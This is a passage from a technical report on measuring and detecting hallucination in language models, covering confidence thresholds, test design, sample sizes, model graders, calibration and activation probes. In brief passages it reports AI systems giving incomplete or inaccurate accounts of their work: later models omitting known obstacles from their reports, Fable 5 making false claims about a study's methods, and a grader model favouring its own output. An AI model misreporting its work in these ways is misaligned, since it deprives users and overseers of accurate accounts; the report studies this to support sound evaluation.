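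Few studies grade the severity of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed risks to patient safety. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted and how much harm the errors could do. One newer exception, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, grades outputs for acute stroke on a three-point scale from "not harmful" to "highly harmful" and also reports hallucination and omission rates.

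### Official guidance and the problem of pricing harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", as one of twelve risks in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. The profile advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, and not to generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests. It accompanies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

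England's health service has more specific requirements. Its clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, require a hazard log and a written safety case, with a qualified clinician responsible for both. They grade harm on the same five-step scale that Asgari and colleagues used. A hospital that follows them has to consider how a wrong allergy entry could harm a patient, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

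The obvious objection to the threshold is that nobody can put a price on many of these harms. A missed cancer or a wrongly refused benefit has no market rate, unlike an engineer's time, and the person harmed may value the harm very differently from the organisation that sets the figure. Kalai and colleagues concede that assessing different harms is hard, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

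But declining to choose a threshold does not avoid having one. Any system that answers some questions and declines others has an implied threshold, and a system that answers everything has a threshold of zero, as if errors were free. Turning the formula round shows what a threshold implies about harm:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

If a tool answers whenever it is at least 80% confident, then $L = 4$, which means its owners are treating a wrong answer as no worse than the loss of four right ones. If a right answer saves £10, they are assuming that an error costs £40. A clinician who cannot put a figure on a wrong dose can still say that it costs more than £40, which is enough to reject the 80% threshold.

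A rough estimate is therefore useful, though the choice of figure still matters. The threshold allows a chance of error of $1 - t = 1/(1+L)$, so doubling the estimated harm from £990 to £1,980 roughly halves the allowed chance, from 1% to 0.5%. A team unsure of the harm can calculate the threshold for a low and a high estimate and see whether the decision changes. Some people will insist that no amount of saved time could justify a single wrong dose. That view corresponds to letting $L$ grow without limit, in which case $t$ approaches 1 and the model should leave questions about doses to someone else.

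## Measuring the hallucination rate on the task itself

A confidence threshold sets how much error a team can accept, but the team still has to measure how often its model is wrong. Published rates are little help. In 2025, at least three were published for OpenAI's GPT-5. The software company Vectara measured 1.4% on a test of whether a model sticks to the document in its prompt, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives 49% on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives 81% on another set of hard factual questions. The tests ran different versions and settings of GPT-5, but most of the gap comes from differences in the tasks and in how the rate was defined. A hospital that wants summaries of its own records cannot take its error rate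 from any of these tests.

### Building the test

The best test cases are real requests. If the system is already running, the team can draw a random sample from its logs and remove personal details. If not, the team can sample last year's referrals, queries or drawings. The sample should be random because people who choose examples by hand tend to choose tidy ones, with every page attached and a clear question.

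Even a random sample may contain few requests that lack essential information, and those are the requests most likely to make a model invent something. The team should therefore add some by taking complete requests and removing the medication list, the load or the attachment. Someone then has to check that the shortened requests are unanswerable, since many of the prompts that Afrasyab shortened could still be answered. A broken tool creates the same kind of gap. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

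The added cases need a rate of their own, because they are more common in the test than in real work. Suppose a model makes errors on 3% of 200 ordinary requests and on 20% of 100 requests with something missing. Pooling them gives 26 errors in 300, or 8.7%. If only 5% of real requests have something missing, the rate to expect in service is

$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 3.85\% .$$

Graders can mark a short answer right or wrong, but they need to split a long one into single claims. "Mrs Okafor, 71, takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and had a normal scan in March" contains five claims: her age, the drug, the reason for it, a scan in March and its result. If the scan was in May, one of the five is wrong, but a grader who judges the sentence as a whole can only mark all of it right or wrong.

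Each claim then gets one of four labels. It is right if the source material supports it, wrong if the material contradicts it, and unsupported if the material does neither. The fourth label, abstained, is for an "I don't know" or a request for information. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination even if it turns out to be true, because the reader will assume it came from the record. Finding omissions takes a separate pass through the source, since no claim in the output corresponds to them.

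Whoever labels the claims should also grade how much harm each error could do, using definitions the team wrote before anyone saw the results. Asgari and colleagues used two reviewers and had a senior clinician settle disagreements, which is a reasonable model.

The team also has to test exactly what it will deploy, including the model version, the instructions and the reasoning setting. This is easy to get wrong. OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical chats, 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

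### Running each case more than once

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. Its score might fall to 86% if a question counts as correct only when the model gets it and its close variants right on every try.

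If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest, requiring consistency would not lower its score. A drop of eleven points means that on roughly one question in nine, whether the model answers correctly depends on the attempt or the wording. Someone who tries such a question once and gets a right answer will wrongly conclude that the model can handle it.

A model's average score can stay stable even when its individual answers vary between runs. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through their test ten times, and the overall scores hardly moved, so they publish results from a single pass. That is sound for ranking models over thousands of questions, where lucky and unlucky answers cancel out, but an unlucky answer can still harm the patient who receives it.

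### What the rate is a share of

AA-Omniscience shows how much a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the original version from 6,000 short questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. The models have no tools to look anything up and are told to answer only if they are confident. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

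Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the shares of questions with correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answers. Jackson and colleagues report three numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = c, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,(c - i), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} .$$

In November 2025 only three models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those two numbers is the share of wrong answers, about 12%, and the remaining 9% are partial answers and abstentions.

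| Fable 5.2's wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions it attempted | 12% to 13% |
| Questions it did not get fully right | 57% |

All three rates describe the same wrong answers. The last, 57%, is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. (Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so this figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.) A user who wants to know how many answers will be wrong needs one of the first two rows.

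The third measure can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of every hundred questions, all ones it now declines, it would be right on 84% and still wrong on 12%. Without any new errors, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on this measure, at 4%, so it can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third at 8%. A model that small probably achieved its low rate mostly by declining to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in the 2025 paper, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, so its net score was negative.

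Which of two models is better depends on the error penalty $L$, the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The net score fixes $L$ at 1. For any other value, the score per 100 questions is the number right minus $L$ times the number wrong. Compare Fable 5.2 with an invented model that gets 50% right and 2% wrong, which gives it the same 4% hallucination rate as Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 is ahead when

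$$79 - 12L > 50 - 2L ,$$

that is, while $L$ is below 2.9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.74. Above that, the invented model's caution is worth more than Fable's knowledge. The crossing point moves a long way with the invented model's accuracy, even if its hallucination rate stays at 4%.

| Invented model: right | Invented model: wrong | Fable 5.2 is better while $L$ is below |
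|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 1.2% | 0.8 |

A system that declines every question scores zero. Fable 5.2 scores below zero when $L$ passes about 6.6, and the invented model with 50% accuracy does so when $L$ passes 25. At the engineering firm's $L$ of 99, declining every question would therefore beat both. However, these questions are hard by design, and either model might behave differently under stricter instructions. The ranking of models also varies by subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the first version of the benchmark, ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and Grok 4 first in health.

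### One false claim in a long document

The unit of counting matters as much as the denominator. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of its claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, according to Aigazine. If each claim has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance that a document of $n$ claims contains at least one error is

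$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 15% of 20-claim documents and 55% of 100-claim documents will contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misread date can make several claims wrong, so the true share of affected documents is usually lower. Even so, a low error rate per claim can leave a large share of long reports needing correction.

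The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 scores each document as a whole. Artificial Analysis built it with Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. It contains 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. A panel of three judges grades each document against a list of criteria, and the benchmark also checks it against the task's source documents. A memo that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

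Failing a whole document for one material invention is harsh, but it fits the use, because a lawyer has to file the whole brief and an invented fact can discredit the parts that are sound. However, a memo with one invention scores the same as a memo with ten, so the score is less useful for finding out what to fix. Scoring by document also needs more cases than scoring by claim. With 120 tasks and a pass rate near half, the margin of error is about nine points either way. Once a team has defined "material", it can use the rate per document to decide whether to deploy and the rate per claim to see what is going wrong.

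### How many cases are enough

Suppose a team tests 300 requests and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a model with a rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent cases without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

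Finding no hallucinations in 300 cases puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. Each of Asgari and colleagues' experiments used 25 notes. Even if none of the 25 had contained a hallucination, the rate could still have been as high as 11%.

Errors raise the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. A team that finds three errors in 300 cases has measured a rate of 1% but can only rule out rates above 2.6%. Comparing two models takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 1,100 cases for each model. Running both models on the same cases reduces that number somewhat.

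The formula assumes independent cases. Running sixty requests five times each still gives only sixty independent cases, though the repeats are useful for measuring consistency. Claims from the same document are not independent either. If each document has $m$ claims and the correlation between errors within a document is $\rho$, the effective number of claims is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 100 documents of 20 claims each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 2,000 claims to the equivalent of about 690.

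Test cases also become less useful with reuse. If a team finds two errors, rewrites the instructions and gets a clean result on the same 300 cases, it has fixed those two errors but learned little about how the system will handle the next 300 requests. The final measurement therefore needs cases that nobody used while improving the system. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on its published and private questions. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

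### When a model does the grading

Three thousand documents of 20 claims each contain 60,000 claims. That is far more than most teams can label by hand, so they usually have another language model do it. Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash because its labels agreed most closely with the humans'. Every grader still makes mistakes, which may not be random.

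A grader may favour its own output. In Afrasyab's test with shortened medical messages, GPT-5.5 rated its own replies overconfident about half as often as other companies' models did, a much wider gap than for the other three models in the test. A grader may also favour longer answers. OpenAI warns that HealthBench can reward them because they have more chances to satisfy its criteria, and deducts points for length to compensate. This bias is particularly unhelpful for measuring hallucination, because longer answers also contain more claims that could be false.

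A team can correct for such mistakes if people label part of the sample. Let $r$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of real errors that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. The share of all claims it flags is then

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f} .$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader flags 5% of claims, catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, the true rate is $0.03/0.78$, or about 3.8%. The correction matters most when errors are rare. If the true rate were 0.5%, this grader would flag about 2.4% of claims, and more than four-fifths of those flags would be false alarms.

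A random set of human labels is an inefficient way to measure $s$. At an error rate of 4%, 500 labelled claims contain only about 20 errors. If the grader caught 16 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. It is better to sample the flagged and unflagged claims separately. Say people check 200 flagged claims and confirm 123 as errors, then check 1,000 unflagged ones and find 8 errors that the grader missed. The estimate is

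$$0.05 \times \frac{123}{200} + 0.95 \times \frac{8}{1000} \approx 3.8\% .$$

The weak point of the estimate is the 8, which by chance could as easily have been 4 or 15. That would have moved the estimate to about 3.5% or 4.5%, so most of the extra human effort should go into checking claims that the grader passed. These reviewers should give their own labels before seeing the grader's. They will sometimes disagree, as Afrasyab's two clinicians did, and the team should report how often.

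### Reading the figures in system cards

Developers describe a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. The cards for recent models cover hallucination, but the test conditions make the numbers hard to apply to anyone else's work.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test may also favor newer models, because it selects for errors that an earlier model made and not for any new ones that Astra tends to make.

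Developers sometimes report only the change in hallucination rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. These prompts are close to the work this report covers, but a relative reduction is not enough to judge whether a model is good enough. The same reduction would lower a 10% hallucination rate to 4.75% and a 1% rate to less than 0.5%.

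Anthropic tests its models on closed-book questions, which they have to answer from memory. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy was slightly lower. Where a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good, those extra errors would make Mythos 5.1 the worse choice. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested that model for factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations". Separate figures are more useful than a single one because a model can handle one kind of missing information well and another badly.

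The 4% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an outside measurement with a stated denominator, but it too covers only recall from memory.

A model that makes few false statements can also mislead by leaving things out of its reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November card for the two models that followed GPT-6 Astra. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A grader that checks only the claims in a report will miss these omissions, just as it misses omissions from a clinical note.

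OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, using each model's best score at any reasoning effort. The benchmark appears among the alignment results, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent what it can do. The two scores have about the same ratio, so the 4.2% is probably the rate of false claims about the model's own abilities, such as offering to send an email when it has no access to email. If so, it doesn't measure how often Astra gets a dose or a date wrong.

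The figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. The margin of error from chance alone would be about 1.8 points on either side of 4.2% with 500 items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

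## Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

An error rate is an average over many answers, but the confidence threshold applies to each one, so a team also needs to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Four signals can provide this estimate: the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, the confidence the model states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, and the activity inside the network while the model generates the answer.

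A signal can be useful because it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, or because it is calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. A signal that scores every right answer at 99% and every wrong one at 98% ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but does not separate rainy days from dry ones. Labelled data can correct poor calibration, but poor ranking usually calls for a different signal.

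### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so this signal requires no extra generation. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Since longer answers multiply more numbers below one, developers usually average the logarithms instead:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens}) .$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, and the averaged version, $e^s$, is about 0.71.

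This works best when one token carries the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the probability also depends on the wording. If a model gives "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital is Paris" 20%, all the probability is on the same city, but no single wording gets more than 50%. It is more dangerous when the estimate is too high. In "take 50 mg twice a day with food", only the number may be in doubt, but the predictable words around it raise the average token probability.

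Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested the averaged score on Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was 0.81 on short trivia answers but only 0.64 on long medical ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested it with the same model on six test sets and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56, which is near chance. However, four of those sets put ready-made answers in the prompt, so the score measured the probability the model gave to text it had not written, which is not quite the same as its confidence in its own answers.

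Many users cannot get token probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not use these probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because the commercial interfaces did not support them. On an open Llama model that did provide them, the probabilities were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Any user can ask in the prompt for a probability from 0 to 100 along with the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 commercial models and 200 unpublished four-option questions, running each question three times. Some questions required exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

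They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence will score $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$ on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing.

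The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It scored 0.103, which means its stated confidence did separate some right answers from wrong ones.

Results for newer models are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance files. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, averaging 98.5%, but got 83% right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that range. When the rest of the files were added, Fable 5 also showed a gap between confidence and accuracy, of nearly five points. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in this harder version had a stated confidence of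 80% or more. The marking program had rejected some correct answers for their format, and provisional re-marking lowered that share to about 50%.

Calibration on one task is a poor predictor of calibration on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that on logic proofs, GPT-5.2's accuracy at its highest confidence level was within one percentage point of its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 was off by 12 points at the same level.

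### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model invents an answer, it may well invent a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences of wording:

1. Ask the question once at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest tokens. This is the answer to be scored.
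2. Ask the same question ten more times at temperature 1, so that the answers can vary.
3. Sort the ten answers into groups. Compare each with the first member of every existing group, using a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. If both directions hold, add the answer to that group, and if no group fits, start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$ by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups sum to 1. Without access to token probabilities, use the share of the ten answers that fall in the group.
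5. Compute the entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers give the first, three the second, and one names another protein. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 .$$

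If all ten agree, $H = -1 \ln 1 = 0$, and if all ten differ, $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The entropy does not depend on which group is right, so it would still be 0.90 if the six answers named the wrong mutation.

For a longer text, the method splits it into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times. Each claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

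Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability it gives to the best one being true, reached 0.698. A version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the full one, so it is an option for users who cannot see token probabilities.

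Later work has improved the grouping step. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so overestimated the uncertainty. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also point out that the groups can depend on the order of the answers. They let each answer belong partly to several groups and report steadier estimates when there are few samples.

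Semantic entropy has scored lower in other tests. On its own, it reached 0.595 on the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), and an adapted version reached 0.60 on long medical answers from Llama-3.3-70B in tests by Obeso and colleagues. The original figure therefore seems to apply better to short factual questions than to the long, mixed documents that most offices produce.

Sampling is also expensive when the task is long. In Sánchez's test with the full set of files, each Fable 5 answer cost about 64 cents, so sampling ten more would add over $6 per question.

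### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a network. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers $h$, called its activations. A linear probe turns these into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucination,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}} ,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe can flag a name or date as the model writes it, with almost no delay.

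The hard part of training a probe is getting labels. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked whether it was supported. The researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 answers and compared them with semantic entropy. For a stronger kind of probe, they also trained adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

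| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or maths sets. This reverses the result of Farquhar and colleagues, whose probe reached only 0.687. But they trained their probe on 400 examples per question set and used only the final layer, so the results may differ mostly because of how well the probes were trained.

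An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. If the cut-off allows false alarms on 10% of sound items, the best probe catches about 70% of invented ones in long text. In a report with 100 names, dates and figures, ten of them invented, it would catch about seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag about nine of the 90 sound ones. The labels are also imperfect, as a human checker agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. Because the method looks for invented items, it can also miss a false link between two real ones, such as a real drug prescribed for the wrong disease.

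In the most extensive 2026 test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other open models of up to 72 billion parameters, with much less encouraging results on unfamiliar material. They also found that several popular test sets are flawed. On HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the right and wrong answers, without running a language model, scored 0.98. A detector with a similar score on that set may not be detecting hallucination at all.

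On HaluBench, a question-answering set, the best probes reached 0.91 and the wording program reached 0.77, so some of the probes' score may also come from surface differences. The same probes performed at chance on legal questions and scored about 0.47 on RAGTruth, where a model answers from documents it is given. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method beat chance on RAGTruth, but their results list 0.78 for one that compares activations across ten samples. That result deserves a repeat test before anyone relies on it or on their conclusion.

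Probes performed worse when moved between subjects. One trained on HaluBench scored 0.52 on medical questions and 0.48 on legal ones. One trained on the medical questions scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it mostly ranked the answers backwards. Performance also depends on the task, even without a change of subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 for classifiers trained and tested in the same field, but only 0.585 for finding security flaws in code.

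The probes of Obeso and colleagues did carry over to medical text, so probes can still work when the subject changes. They were trained on varied, long answers, including legal and biographical ones. Both studies leave doubt about whether probes work on text that has to match a supplied document. Obeso and colleagues did not train theirs to detect mismatches with a document, which are the errors that matter most in a discharge summary.

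### Errors the model makes every time

Semantic entropy is zero when ten answers agree, even if they are all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Invented birthdays tend to vary between attempts, but a model repeats the same falsehood each time if it appears throughout the training text.

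Such errors are common enough to matter. When LLaMA3-8B answered questions from SQuAD ten times each, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten answers, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but resampling may miss a larger share of them.

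Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The drop is partly a result of how Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors, which was for their agreement. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than errors that are always the same.

The other signals' scores also fell, which is more informative. Token probabilities scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and P(True) between 0.53 and 0.75. Probes tested on the question set they were trained on scored highest, at 0.75 to 0.86, down from 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied.

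A different model can help identify errors, because it may not make the same errors itself. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

That independence is limited, since the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions in Sánchez's test. The average correlation between their results was 0.43, or 0.21 after the provisional re-marking, where zero would mean their failures were unrelated. Agreement between two companies' models is evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than two independent checks would give.

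### Why post-training can spoil calibration

Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If the model is then trained with a reward of one point for each right answer, splitting its answers 60–40 earns $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points on average, while always answering A earns 0.6. The reward therefore favours a model that always answers A. If we sample that model ten times, all ten answers will agree, and on 40% of such questions they will all be wrong.

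In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models avoid this. They argue that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that an easy adjustment would fix, whether in the meanings of answers or in their exact wording. Such an adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers would divide among the possible meanings.

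They tested this in over 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

The most direct evidence that training on preferences can worsen calibration comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour answers that people or programs preferred, was much less well calibrated. All three belong to a single family of small models, but comparing them isolates the effect of the training step better than comparing unrelated models would.

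### Why reasoning text may not reveal doubt

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step builds on the text so far. Once a chain of reasoning has reached "so the total load is 42", the model will give 42 a high probability in its final answer, even if another attempt would have reached 48. The model's uncertainty appears as differences between attempts, so a reader cannot find it by looking for signs of hesitation in a single attempt.

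Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts disagreed with it. The share of attempts that agreed therefore understated how reliable the most common answer was. Post-trained models that reasoned were instead overconfident on harder maths.

A model's activations can also contain signs of an error that don't appear in its text. On HaluBench, asking Llama-3.3-70B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.91 for probes reading the same model's activations. Some of that gap may be due to the flaw in the test set.

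Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside three false or unchecked claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed the problem only because Fable 5's account was inconsistent. A single incident cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows why a confident tone and correct figures are not evidence that the accompanying explanation is correct.

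Reasoning can improve the confidence a model states at the end, even if the text before it is not a reliable guide to whether the answer is right. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at higher settings.

### Recalibrating a raw score

A reliability diagram shows whether a model's confidence scores match how often its answers are right. Each point represents a bin of labelled answers with similar confidence, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its answers that were right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. A point based on only five answers may be far from the diagonal by chance.

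The bins from Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents show what to look for.

| Model | Average stated confidence in the bin | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 123 | 82.9% |
| Fable 5 | 94.5% | 97 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | 86.2% | 20 | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 | 71.2% | 5 | 80.0% |
| Fable 5 | 40.0% | 1 | 100% |

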